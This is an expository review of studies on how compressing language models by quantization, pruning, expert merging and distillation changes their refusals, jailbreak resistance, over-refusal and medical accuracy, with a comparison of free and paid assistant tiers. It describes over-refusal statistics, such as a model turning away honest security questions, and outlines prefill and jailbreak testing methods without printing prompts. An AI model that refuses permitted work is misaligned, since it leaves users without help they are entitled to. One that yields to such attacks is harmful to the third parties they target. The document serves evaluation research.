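A model can know what is dangerous and still help with it, so a multiple-choice safety test can miss the loss of refusals. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. Both scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test. When the two models had to write answers to hard questions, an AI judge rated 93% of the normal model's answers safe and 63% of the altered copy's.

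Paying for a hosted assistant doesn't guarantee that compression hasn't weakened its refusals, because a server can compress the model's working memory of the conversation as well as its weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes compression of this memory as a default in the software that companies use to serve models. Xu and colleagues tested it on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. At one low-bit setting, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

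### Shifts in both directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared quantized builds of three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) with their originals. Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data for them, gave each build and its original the same prompts, and included 8-bit builds to measure how much the results vary when the weights barely change.

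Depending on the model, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit build's replies matched the original's exactly, and an AI judge gave the two versions' replies different verdicts on 3% to 10% of the prompts. But the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, and the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no change. So a single prompt that the original refuses and the compressed model answers is weak evidence of damage, because there may be another that the original answers and the compressed model refuses.

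Kaya's first test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued it. The AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B did so 6.2 points more often at 4 bits, up from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya, the only human labeller, found a rise of 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. The other two models did not change significantly. This test shows how easily someone can push a model past its refusal, but ordinary users don't write the start of the model's answer. Without any supplied words, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies still rose, from 1.6% to 4.3%.

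The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model write its own opening. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. Neither Qwen model changed significantly. Qwen3-4B's compliance had seemed to rise by 10 percentage points in a preliminary set of 200 prompts, but the rise shrank to 3.8 points in the main test and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

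The rounded version of Llama-3.2-3B looked safer on a jailbreak test, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. A user who phrases an innocent question awkwardly could be slightly worse off with the rounded version.

The results also varied by format. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each build complied, compared with its original. MXFP4 is the 4.25-bit format that OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models, although Kaya applied it to models that had already finished training.

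| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, with a compliant opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Values between −1.3 and +2.5 are too small to distinguish from no change. MXFP4 was the worst of the working builds at predicting the original's text. It produced the largest shift in Llama-3.2-3B but no detectable change in Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in this test. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, which agrees with Kadadekar. Its extra bits don't seem to explain this, because another build of Qwen2.5-3B that also averaged 5 bits per weight became more compliant, by 4.1 points.

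### Shuffled, random and reversed errors

Refusal may be so fragile that any disturbance of the weights, including quantization, would weaken it. Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to the original models, with the same overall size as the real rounding errors.

In the example with four weights, the errors are −0.024, −0.023, +0.001 and 0. Shuffling them might give +0.001, 0, −0.024 and −0.023. Adding the shuffled errors to the original weights gives 0.311, −0.12, 0.046 and 0.477. Shuffling changes the model exactly as much as quantization does, but in different places. Kaya made three shuffled versions of each of the two models that had shifted, and three more with random noise of the same size.

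On average, the false errors changed compliance very little. Qwen2.5-3B became 0.4 points more compliant, compared with 6.2 under the real error, and Llama-3.2-3B became 1.1 points less compliant, compared with 10.3. Individual versions varied much more, with those of Llama-3.2-3B ranging from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more.

Kaya then kept the real pattern of rounding error and changed its size or sign. Doubling the error enlarged both shifts in compliance, to +10.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −17.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. Subtracting the error gave shifts in the opposite direction, −3.0 and +3.7, although neither is significant alone. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B was already 5.8 points less compliant, but its ability to predict the original's text had barely changed, so a developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

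The direction of each shift therefore depended largely on which weights the rounding moved up and which down. Neither the number of bits nor a general weakness of the model determined that direction. Two people can quantize the same model to 4 bits with different methods, test it on the same prompts, and correctly report opposite results.

The experiment does not fully rule out other causes. It used only six false errors per model, and the three shuffled versions of Llama-3.2-3B averaged a drop of almost 5 points, nearly half the drop seen with the real errors. Kaya also measured an internal signal associated with refusal. The real errors moved it in the expected direction, but so did errors in builds whose behaviour stayed the same, so a developer could not use the signal to predict which builds would change.

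### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate was 23 points lower than the baseline's, while Kaya found no significant change in how often it complied. The discrepancy could come from the builds, which were made with different software and so contained different errors, or from the prompts, since Kaya used jailbreaks and Kadadekar's refusal test used plainly worded harmful requests.

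Larger comparisons also conflict. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that every quantization method it tested made models less safe. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) collected about 322,000 responses from nine models and found that in seven of them, attacks succeeded no more often on the 4-bit version than on the original. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 313 forbidden requests. Rounding to 4 bits left the rate of harmful answers unchanged at 2.2% for Gemma-2-9B and 4.8% for Qwen3-4B.

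The studies conflict partly because they tested different models. Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are several generations old. Prasad and Pal found clear damage mainly in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before rounding. The share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This would be expected if rounding first breaks the refusals a model was only barely making.

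The best method also differs between models. Kharinaev and colleagues asked two models 1,067 questions chosen to be difficult and had an AI judge rate the answers. QUIK, a method that leaves the most important weights unrounded, kept Llama-3.1-8B at 93% safe answers, while AWQ reduced it to 90%. The ranking reversed for Mistral-7B, where AWQ lowered the share of safe answers by less than 2 points and QUIK lowered it by more than 8, the largest drop among the three 4-bit methods tested.

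Chen and colleagues also measured more than the effect of rounding, because three of their four methods train the model further during quantization. Such training can damage refusals by itself, even when the examples are harmless. The fourth method, AWQ, allows a cleaner comparison. At one setting for how randomly the software picks words, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 29.8% of the time at full precision and 37.1% at 4 bits. The 8-bit build was almost as bad, at 35.5%, unlike the 8-bit builds in Kaya's study. The paper also compares AWQ's highest rate, 42.4%, with a baseline of 0.3%, but that baseline came from a much easier test. The full-precision model's rate was 25.1% at the setting that produced the 42.4%.

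How researchers recognise refusals can matter more than the quantization. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" misses refusals worded differently. Prosvirnin and colleagues' program counted no refusals from a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, because the model's replies opened by explaining that the request was illegal and then suggested something else. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, which covers the same experiments as Kadadekar's paper, found that keyword matching and the AI judge differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations. AI judges can also miss harmful replies. Kaya's judge found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies to the supplied openings, while the human labels implied 38%. Many of the disputed replies were cut off at the length limit just as they began to comply.

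The same model, scored by the same judge, can refuse a prompt in one run and comply in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at various levels of randomness, without changing any weights. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Prasad and Pal likewise judged random word choice a larger risk than quantization, because up to 53% of decisions were unstable at the highest randomness setting. Ordinary variation can therefore look like an effect of compression when researchers compare only one reply per prompt, especially if they count changed answers without checking whether the total number of refusals changed.

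### Are 4-bit models less safe?

A developer's safety results for the original model do not automatically carry over to the 4-bit build on a user's phone. Some builds have lost many refusals with no visible loss of quality. The loss of safety is more consistent below 4 bits. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Llama-2-7B, the success rate of attacks on AWQ builds rose from 17% at 4 bits to 30% at 3 bits and 39% at 2 bits. Human raters in Kharinaev and colleagues' study judged 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe at full precision and 13% in a 2-bit build, which also produced more gibberish. People whose devices only have enough memory for 2- or 3-bit builds therefore have more reason to worry than people who can run 4-bit ones.

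The claim is wrong about 4-bit models in general, because the effect depends on the particular build. Over-refusal also varies between builds. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless prompts at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits, but some individual models changed much more. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22 percentage points more of these prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15 points fewer. No 8-bit build changed significantly.

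The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of precision. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' test, Qwen3-1.7B at full precision gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the requests. Qwen3-8B did so for 6.7% at full precision and 5.4% after compression to 4 bits. By the file-size formula, the compressed larger model needs about 4.5 GB and the uncompressed smaller one 3.4 GB. A user whose laptop has room for either, but who avoids compression, would end up with the model that gives harmful answers almost four times as often.

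These refusal tests consist largely of requests that would hurt other people, so we learn little from them about cases like the pregnant woman with the headache. Kharinaev and colleagues' multiple-choice test is more relevant because it has separate questions on physical and mental health. Llama-3.1-8B got 83.9% of the physical-health questions right at full precision, 80.6% with QUIK, 78.7% with AWQ and 58.5% with a third 4-bit method, QUIP#. With QUIK, its average over all topics still rose slightly because it did much better on questions about illegal activities, so the average doesn't show the drop on health. Mistral-7B's physical-health score did not fall with AWQ.

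## Pruned, merged and distilled models

Quantization rounds a model's weights but keeps all of them. Developers can also compress a model by deleting weights, merging parts of it, or training a smaller model to imitate it. Deleting layers has removed a large share of small models' refusals, and whether retraining restores them depends on the training examples. A small model may also give dangerous advice because it never learned the right answer, and training it to refuse more often would not fix that.

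### Deleting single weights

A pruning program scores each weight for importance and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The simplest score is the weight's size. A popular method called Wanda multiplies the size by the typical strength of the weight's inputs, measured on sample text. A weight of 0.07 with a typical input of 10 scores 0.7, and a weight of 0.50 with a typical input of 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first.

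The sample used to judge which weights are important is usually ordinary text. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) used 128 passages from a collection of web pages. A weight that receives strong inputs only when someone asks how to build a bomb would look unimportant on such text. Pruning could therefore remove part of a safeguard without affecting the model's ordinary writing.

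Quantization did better than pruning in an early comparison. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested four pruning methods and three quantization methods on Llama-2 and Tülu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Quantization mostly preserved the models' levels of bias and toxicity, while pruned models diverged from the originals once about 40% of their weights were removed. On a test of truthfulness, a 7-billion-weight Tülu-2 model scored 57.7%, and its quantized copies scored between 55.3% and 57.8%. Copies with half their weights removed scored between 29.7% and 57.5%, depending on the pruning method. Some pruned models looked less toxic than the original, but only because the classifier rated their garbled text as harmless. The researchers did not measure refusals, and they removed scattered weights rather than whole layers.

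Rath and Maliakkal added newer models and a test of stereotypes. When they used Wanda to delete half of Mistral-7B's weights, perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini barely changed with half their weights deleted but got much worse with 70% deleted.

People with cheap phones have little reason to use models pruned by setting scattered weights to zero. Rath and Maliakkal found that this kind of pruning saved no storage or time on an Apple computer, because ordinary software stores and multiplies a zero like any other number.

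### Deleting whole layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each adjusting the output of the one before. Removing entire layers saves memory. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) took four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, small enough for many phones, and removed the layers that changed their input least. Two models lost 2 of their 16 layers each, one lost 4 of 24 and one lost 7 of 28.

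The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 harmful prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Pruning also damaged other abilities, and no model kept more than 7% of its original score in mathematics. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers the models did give contained usable help, and models this damaged may often have written nonsense.

Developers normally retrain a pruned model briefly before releasing it. Dhoka and colleagues used a million tokens from six datasets for this retraining, with the unpruned model's replies as the correct answers. One dataset mixed harmful and harmless prompts. When all six datasets contributed equally, the pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B returned to its original behaviour, which included refusing more than half of the harmless prompts.

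The study also tested an automatic planner that searched for the mix of examples that would restore the most skills overall. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that mix included no safety examples.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Pruned, then retrained without safety examples | 50% | 6% |

A common safety score averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original scores 73% and the retrained copy 72%, so a developer who looked only at this average would miss that refusals of harmful prompts fell by almost half. The retrained copy also answers more harmless prompts, so someone who mostly asks harmless questions might prefer it.

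Pruning can also strengthen a safeguard if it removes weights linked to unsafe answers. The method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) does this, and it raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

### Pruning and merging experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights are used per token. The computer still has to hold all of them in memory, which takes 61 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 17 GB even at 4.5 bits. Compressing such a model mainly affects people who use it through a low-cost service or own an expensive computer.

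Expert pruning deletes the experts that contribute least on sample text. Expert merging combines similar experts into one by averaging their weights. Merging takes away the router's separate control over each expert (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026, *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*), even though it seems gentler than pruning because something of every expert survives.

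Suppose the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends harmful requests to expert A, which raises the score of "I can't" by 2 points, and ordinary questions to expert B, which doesn't change the score. Merging the two might produce an expert that raises the score by 1 point for both kinds of request. The model would then refuse harmful requests less firmly and harmless ones more often. Deleting B instead would leave A intact, and the router would send ordinary questions to other experts, but deleting A would remove its contribution to refusals.

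*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, 2026), a poster at a symposium of the ICML machine-learning conference, compared compression methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, and also varied the proportion of safety data. Merging with HC-SMoE, which groups experts by the similarity of their outputs, produced the most unstable results. Quantization was generally steadier, though it also changed behaviour. Some heavily pruned models looked steady on fairness benchmarks even though their answers to identical prompts had moved further from the original model's.

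The poster's abstract gives no figures, so it supports a rough ranking of the methods but not an estimate of how much each one reduces safety. Scores can rise as well as fall, so "unstable" doesn't mean uniformly less safe.

Other experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B fit this ranking, although they measured quality rather than safety. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, removed a quarter of the model's experts and tested it on writing tasks from a web-hosting company. Pruning kept 93.6% of the original quality, while a merging method newer than HC-SMoE kept 62.5%. On academic benchmarks, the same two methods scored within a point of each other.

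Quantization did less damage than pruning or merging. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), removing 19% of the experts raised perplexity by 28.5%, while 4-bit quantization (Q4_K_M) raised it by 0.7% and cut the size of the weights by about 70%. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), a 4-bit build also beat a half-pruned 16-bit copy that was twice its file size. Developers who need to save memory therefore have good reason to quantize first, and people with cheap devices are probably more likely to run a quantized model than a pruned or merged one.

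### Why the sample text matters

Szentmiklossy found that expert pruning and merging were highly sensitive to the amount of safety data. One likely reason is that refusals depend disproportionately on a few experts, as *SAFEX* (2025) found in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the sample text used to choose which experts to remove contains few harmful requests, these experts may seem unused, and the pruning program may delete them.

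Yamaguchi and colleagues found a similar effect with medical text. They deleted half the experts of Qwen3.6 35B, using only biomedical examples to choose which to keep, and the model scored 0.69 on general tasks. When they added general examples to the sample, that score rose to 0.92, while accuracy on medical questions fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Safety examples may protect refusals in the same way, but the proportion that worked best isn't in Szentmiklossy's abstract.

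A developer may also be able to repair some of the damage without changing the experts. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) reports that retraining only the router consistently recovered some of the lost performance after pruning or merging. The gains were largest in models with many small experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that writes out its thinking before it answers. It also released six smaller "student" models, made by training Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on about 800,000 examples. A student can inherit safe behaviour from the original Qwen or Llama model, but the new training can weaken that behaviour even if no example is harmful.

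*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest student with its starting model and its teacher. The table gives the share of responses that an AI judge rated safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | Distilled 70B (student) | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set of harmful requests | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
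| Misuse of a code-running tool | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, but safer than its teacher on cyberattacks. It also fully answered fewer harmless prompts than the starting model (94.8%, compared with 96.8%). Three of the four tests concern cybersecurity, where the victims are usually people other than the user.

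Chinese-language tests gave a more mixed result. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with ordinary chat versions of the models they were built from. The tests used multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should decline. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's figure first, then the student's.

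| Model | Risk recognised | Risky questions declined | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
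| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Four of the six students were worse at recognising risk, but four gave fewer harmful answers. The 70-billion-weight student looked less safe than Llama 3.3 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but gave about half as many harmful answers as Llama 3.3 in these tests. The two sets of tests differed in language, topics and scoring, so "distillation makes models less safe" is too broad a conclusion even for this pair.

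Better training examples can repair much of the weakness. Zhang and colleagues retrained R1 and the models distilled from it on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning problems. The share of risky questions that the models declined rose by about 18 percentage points, with no significant loss in reasoning.

The choice of teacher also affects safety. According to *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student succeeded between 54% and 80% of the time on four benchmarks. Training it on safety reasoning from stronger models lowered these rates markedly, while training it on its own reasoning helped only a little. These distilled models are almost two years old, and newer ones may have been trained on better examples.

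### Small and large models of one family

Larger models in Zhang and colleagues' table were generally better at recognising risk, but they did not refuse many more risky questions. From the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to the 14-billion-weight one, recognition rose from 51.5% to 91.6%, while the share of risky questions refused rose only from 59.0% to 63.9%. The 32-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-weight one on both measures. The larger Llama model recognised risk more often than the smaller one but gave more harmful answers. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, because the two smallest Qwen models were specialised in mathematics and the larger Llama model came from a later release.

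In Prosvirnin and colleagues' English-language results, the newer Qwen3 models also did not improve steadily with size. The 1.7-billion-weight model was much worse than the larger ones, but the 8-billion-weight model did no better than the 4-billion-weight one.

Differences in training explain some of what looks like an effect of size. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73% in Dhoka and colleagues' study on the average of refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, while OLMo-2-1B, which has slightly fewer weights, scored 85%. Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned to refuse but was poor at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. OLMo's score suggests that a model of this size can do better.

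### Lost training and limited ability

Testing a compressed model and its original on the same requests shows whether compression caused a failure. If the original refuses a request and the compressed copy complies, the copy has lost trained behaviour, and further training on examples of that behaviour can often restore it. If the original fails too, switching to it would not help the user.

Compression can also remove facts, and refusal examples will not restore them. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Even after mild quantization or pruning, 22% to 35% of previously correct answers became wrong. The models' median confidence in these new errors was still roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so users could not rely on the models to sound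 unsure.

Pruned models can make errors that a test counting only refusals would miss. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model with a quarter of its experts removed changed a medical measurement from nanograms to milligrams per millilitre, a millionfold error. Two of the three AI judges missed it. Nemotron 3 put unsupported claims into 44.7% of its summaries of scientific papers after half its experts were removed, up from 20.1%.

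The pregnant woman with a headache and swollen hands needs a model that recognises the danger and tells her to get checked urgently. Nothing in her question calls for a refusal. Safety training can help, because a developer can list the main danger signs in pregnancy and train even a small model on many ways of describing them. Developers cannot cover every drug combination or rare illness this way, and a model with few weights can store less of this knowledge.

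Subtle signs of a crisis probably pose a similar problem. A small model can learn to respond with care when someone mentions suicide, but it may still miss the risk when a user says only that he has found a home for his dog and paid off his debts. Training it to react to every such hint would produce false alarms for people who are just moving house.

A larger model or reliable reference text could fill some knowledge gaps, but the text helps only if the model can use it. The Zanzibar assistant's developers found that the bottleneck was its small model, not the document search.

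Restoring lost refusals can take little computing power. Dhoka and colleagues did most of their Llama and Qwen runs on laptop graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, so a company that prunes a small model saves very little by leaving safety examples out of the retraining. No step requiring so little computing power would give a phone-sized model the medical knowledge of a large one, but an app could pass difficult questions to a larger hosted model whenever the phone has a signal.

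## Free and paid versions of the same assistant

Unlike people who run a model on their own phone, free ChatGPT users keep the safeguards that OpenAI runs on its servers, but they get a different model from subscribers. In August 2026 the free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, avoided dangerous answers about as often as the paid one, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Luna did worse on medical questions written for clinicians and made more factual mistakes. The differences between the free and paid models have changed with each new version since.

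The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new model. Google and Anthropic train their own small models, so these results don't apply to Gemini or Claude.

### What the scores measure

Most safety scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August models, give the percentage of difficult conversations in which a model produced nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI based these conversations on real use and chose cases that its existing models handled badly. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean that 7% of everyday conversations go wrong, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way. The choice of cases can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that repeats its predecessors' mistakes will look worse than one that makes new kinds of mistake.

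OpenAI ran these tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores measure the model's own answers, not what users would see. Suppose one model fails on 10% of hard cases and another on 20%, and a classifier catches 80% of the bad answers from each. Users would then see bad answers in 2% and 4% of those cases, respectively. The second rate is still twice the first, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2.

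OpenAI also ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use. Plus and Pro customers can raise Sol's reasoning setting with a slider, but the scores don't show whether doing so makes its answers safer. The scores also don't penalise the model for refusing harmless requests.

### Dangerous answers in August 2026

In the August card, OpenAI describes Luna as a smaller model, so comparing it with Sol is a fair test of whether a small hosted model has weaker model-level safeguards than a flagship of the same generation.

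| Hard cases with no forbidden content in the answer | Luna (Free and Go) | Sol (Plus and Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 86.5% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 92.2% |

Each model leads on four topics. Sol's leads are all below 2 points, while Luna leads by 10 points on gore and 6 on sexual content. OpenAI tested each model for significant differences only against older ChatGPT models, so the smaller gaps between Sol and Luna may be due to chance. Subscribers may see little of Sol's weakness on sexual content, because OpenAI adds a system-level filter against graphic erotic material.

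Self-harm is the topic in the table that most directly concerns the user's own safety, and the two models scored almost the same on it. OpenAI also tested self-harm in three other ways. Luna scored 90.9% and Sol 92.3% on prompts that combined text with an image, and Luna scored 97.7% and Sol 98.7% on cases for users under 18. In long conversations where a simulated user adapted to the model's replies and tried to make it break the policy, Luna's replies followed the policy 91.1% of the time and Sol's 90.1%.

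That last score measures single replies, but a person in crisis may exchange dozens of messages. If every reply had the same independent chance of being safe, Luna would give ten safe replies in a row 39% of the time (0.911¹⁰) and Sol 35% of the time. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures higher, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult. Even so, the difference between the two models' scores is much smaller than the distance of either from a perfect score.

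The other results for teenagers were just as close, with a gap of at most 1.3 points between the models on each of six topics. Both did worst on eating disorders, where Luna scored 81.0% and Sol 80.8%, so a teenager who asked a hard question about extreme dieting would not have gotten a safer answer by paying for a subscription.

In August, the free model's safeguards were not weaker overall, despite its smaller size. For people who use a small model through a well-protected service, this counts against the second premise of the charge. It is only weak evidence about models small enough to run on a phone, because Luna is probably much larger.

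### Health advice and factual errors

A model can avoid everything a policy forbids and still give poor advice. OpenAI measures the quality of medical answers with HealthBench, a set of tests that awards points for meeting written criteria.

| August 2026, score out of 100 | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.5 |
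| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. For HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians might ask, the formula is:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length explains almost none of the 10-point gap between Luna and Sol. Luna's responses averaged 2,920 characters, which lowered its raw score of 46.8 by 2.7 points. Sol's averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its raw score of 56.6 by 2.6 points.

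The gap on the main HealthBench test is much smaller, at 1.7 points. When a pregnant woman asks a free account about her headache and swollen hands, her question is probably closer to those on that test. A midwife in a poor district who uses a free account to check a dose or a diagnosis is asking something closer to the professional test. If the scores carry over to real use, the midwife loses more than the pregnant woman by not having a subscription, and her patients may be harmed as a result.

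Luna was also behind on factual accuracy, mostly outside high-stakes subjects. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, both models improved by a similar amount over the model they replaced. OpenAI also used an AI model with web access to look for errors in two other groups of answers, one from conversations that depended heavily on facts and one from conversations where users had complained about an error. On these answers, Sol cut the error rate by roughly 60% and Luna by about 30%.

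Suppose the older model had made mistakes in 100 answers from one of those other groups. Luna would have made about 70 and Sol about 40, so Luna's users would have seen 1.75 times as many. Most of those mistakes would be harmless. But a wrong deadline for a benefits application can hurt someone with no savings, and a question like that may not have counted as high-stakes in OpenAI's test.

The medical gap closed in September 2026, when OpenAI released the first GPT-6 models. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), added on 22 September, gives GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol the same score on HealthBench Professional, 60.8. Luna had gained almost 17 points in under seven weeks and passed Sol's August score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the progress of both models to training methods similar to those used for Astra, the largest model in the family. The August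 gap was therefore not an inevitable result of Luna's size.

Free users had to wait for that improvement. According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), the September models went to paying customers, and GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in ordinary chats only in October. By then OpenAI had changed the models again. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a Chinese news report on the October system card, says their answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 5,289 characters for Luna and 4,360 for Sol. Under August's formula, those lengths would lower Luna's score by 9.7 points and Sol's by 6.9. A clinician may want the detail, but a frightened patient with a small screen has to search a long answer for the instruction to go to hospital.

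OpenAI runs these tests on its own models and sometimes makes mistakes. On the day it added the appendix, it also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly.

### Jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals

The September card has the clearest gap in favour of the more expensive models. OpenAI tested them on a fixed collection of jailbreaks about biological weapons, violence and computer attacks. It had AI models write the prompts to break through the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's patterns.

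In the high-risk biological category, Astra resisted 97.3% of the jailbreaks, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. Luna therefore failed on 26.2%, nearly twice as often as Sol and about ten times as often as Astra. The three models were released in the same month with very different model-level safeguards, but these refusals protect other people, not the user. An attacker with a free account might benefit from Luna's weakness if the classifiers around the model let the answer through.

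The order reversed on computer attacks, where Luna resisted 87.5% of the jailbreaks and Sol resisted 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones. If so, free users get worse service despite the better score. For example, the owner of a small online shop may ask how an intruder got into her website. If the assistant refuses, she may have nobody else to ask, while a large company can turn to its security staff.

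Because honest questions far outnumber attacks, a small rise in unnecessary refusals can affect more people than a large rise in justified ones. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 questions about computer security come from attackers, whom the two models refuse at the rates above, and that Luna refuses 5% of the 990 honest questions while Sol refuses 3%. Luna would then stop about 0.8 more attackers than Sol and turn away about 20 more honest people. This doesn't prove that Luna is too cautious, because one successful attack can do more damage than 20 refusals, but Luna's jailbreak score doesn't show whether free users are better off.

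A better model can avoid some of this trade-off. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.6 models, refused fewer harmless ones, and added fewer needless or judgemental warnings. The published chart compares Astra with older models, not with GPT-6 Luna, so it doesn't show how many more needless refusals and warnings free users get.

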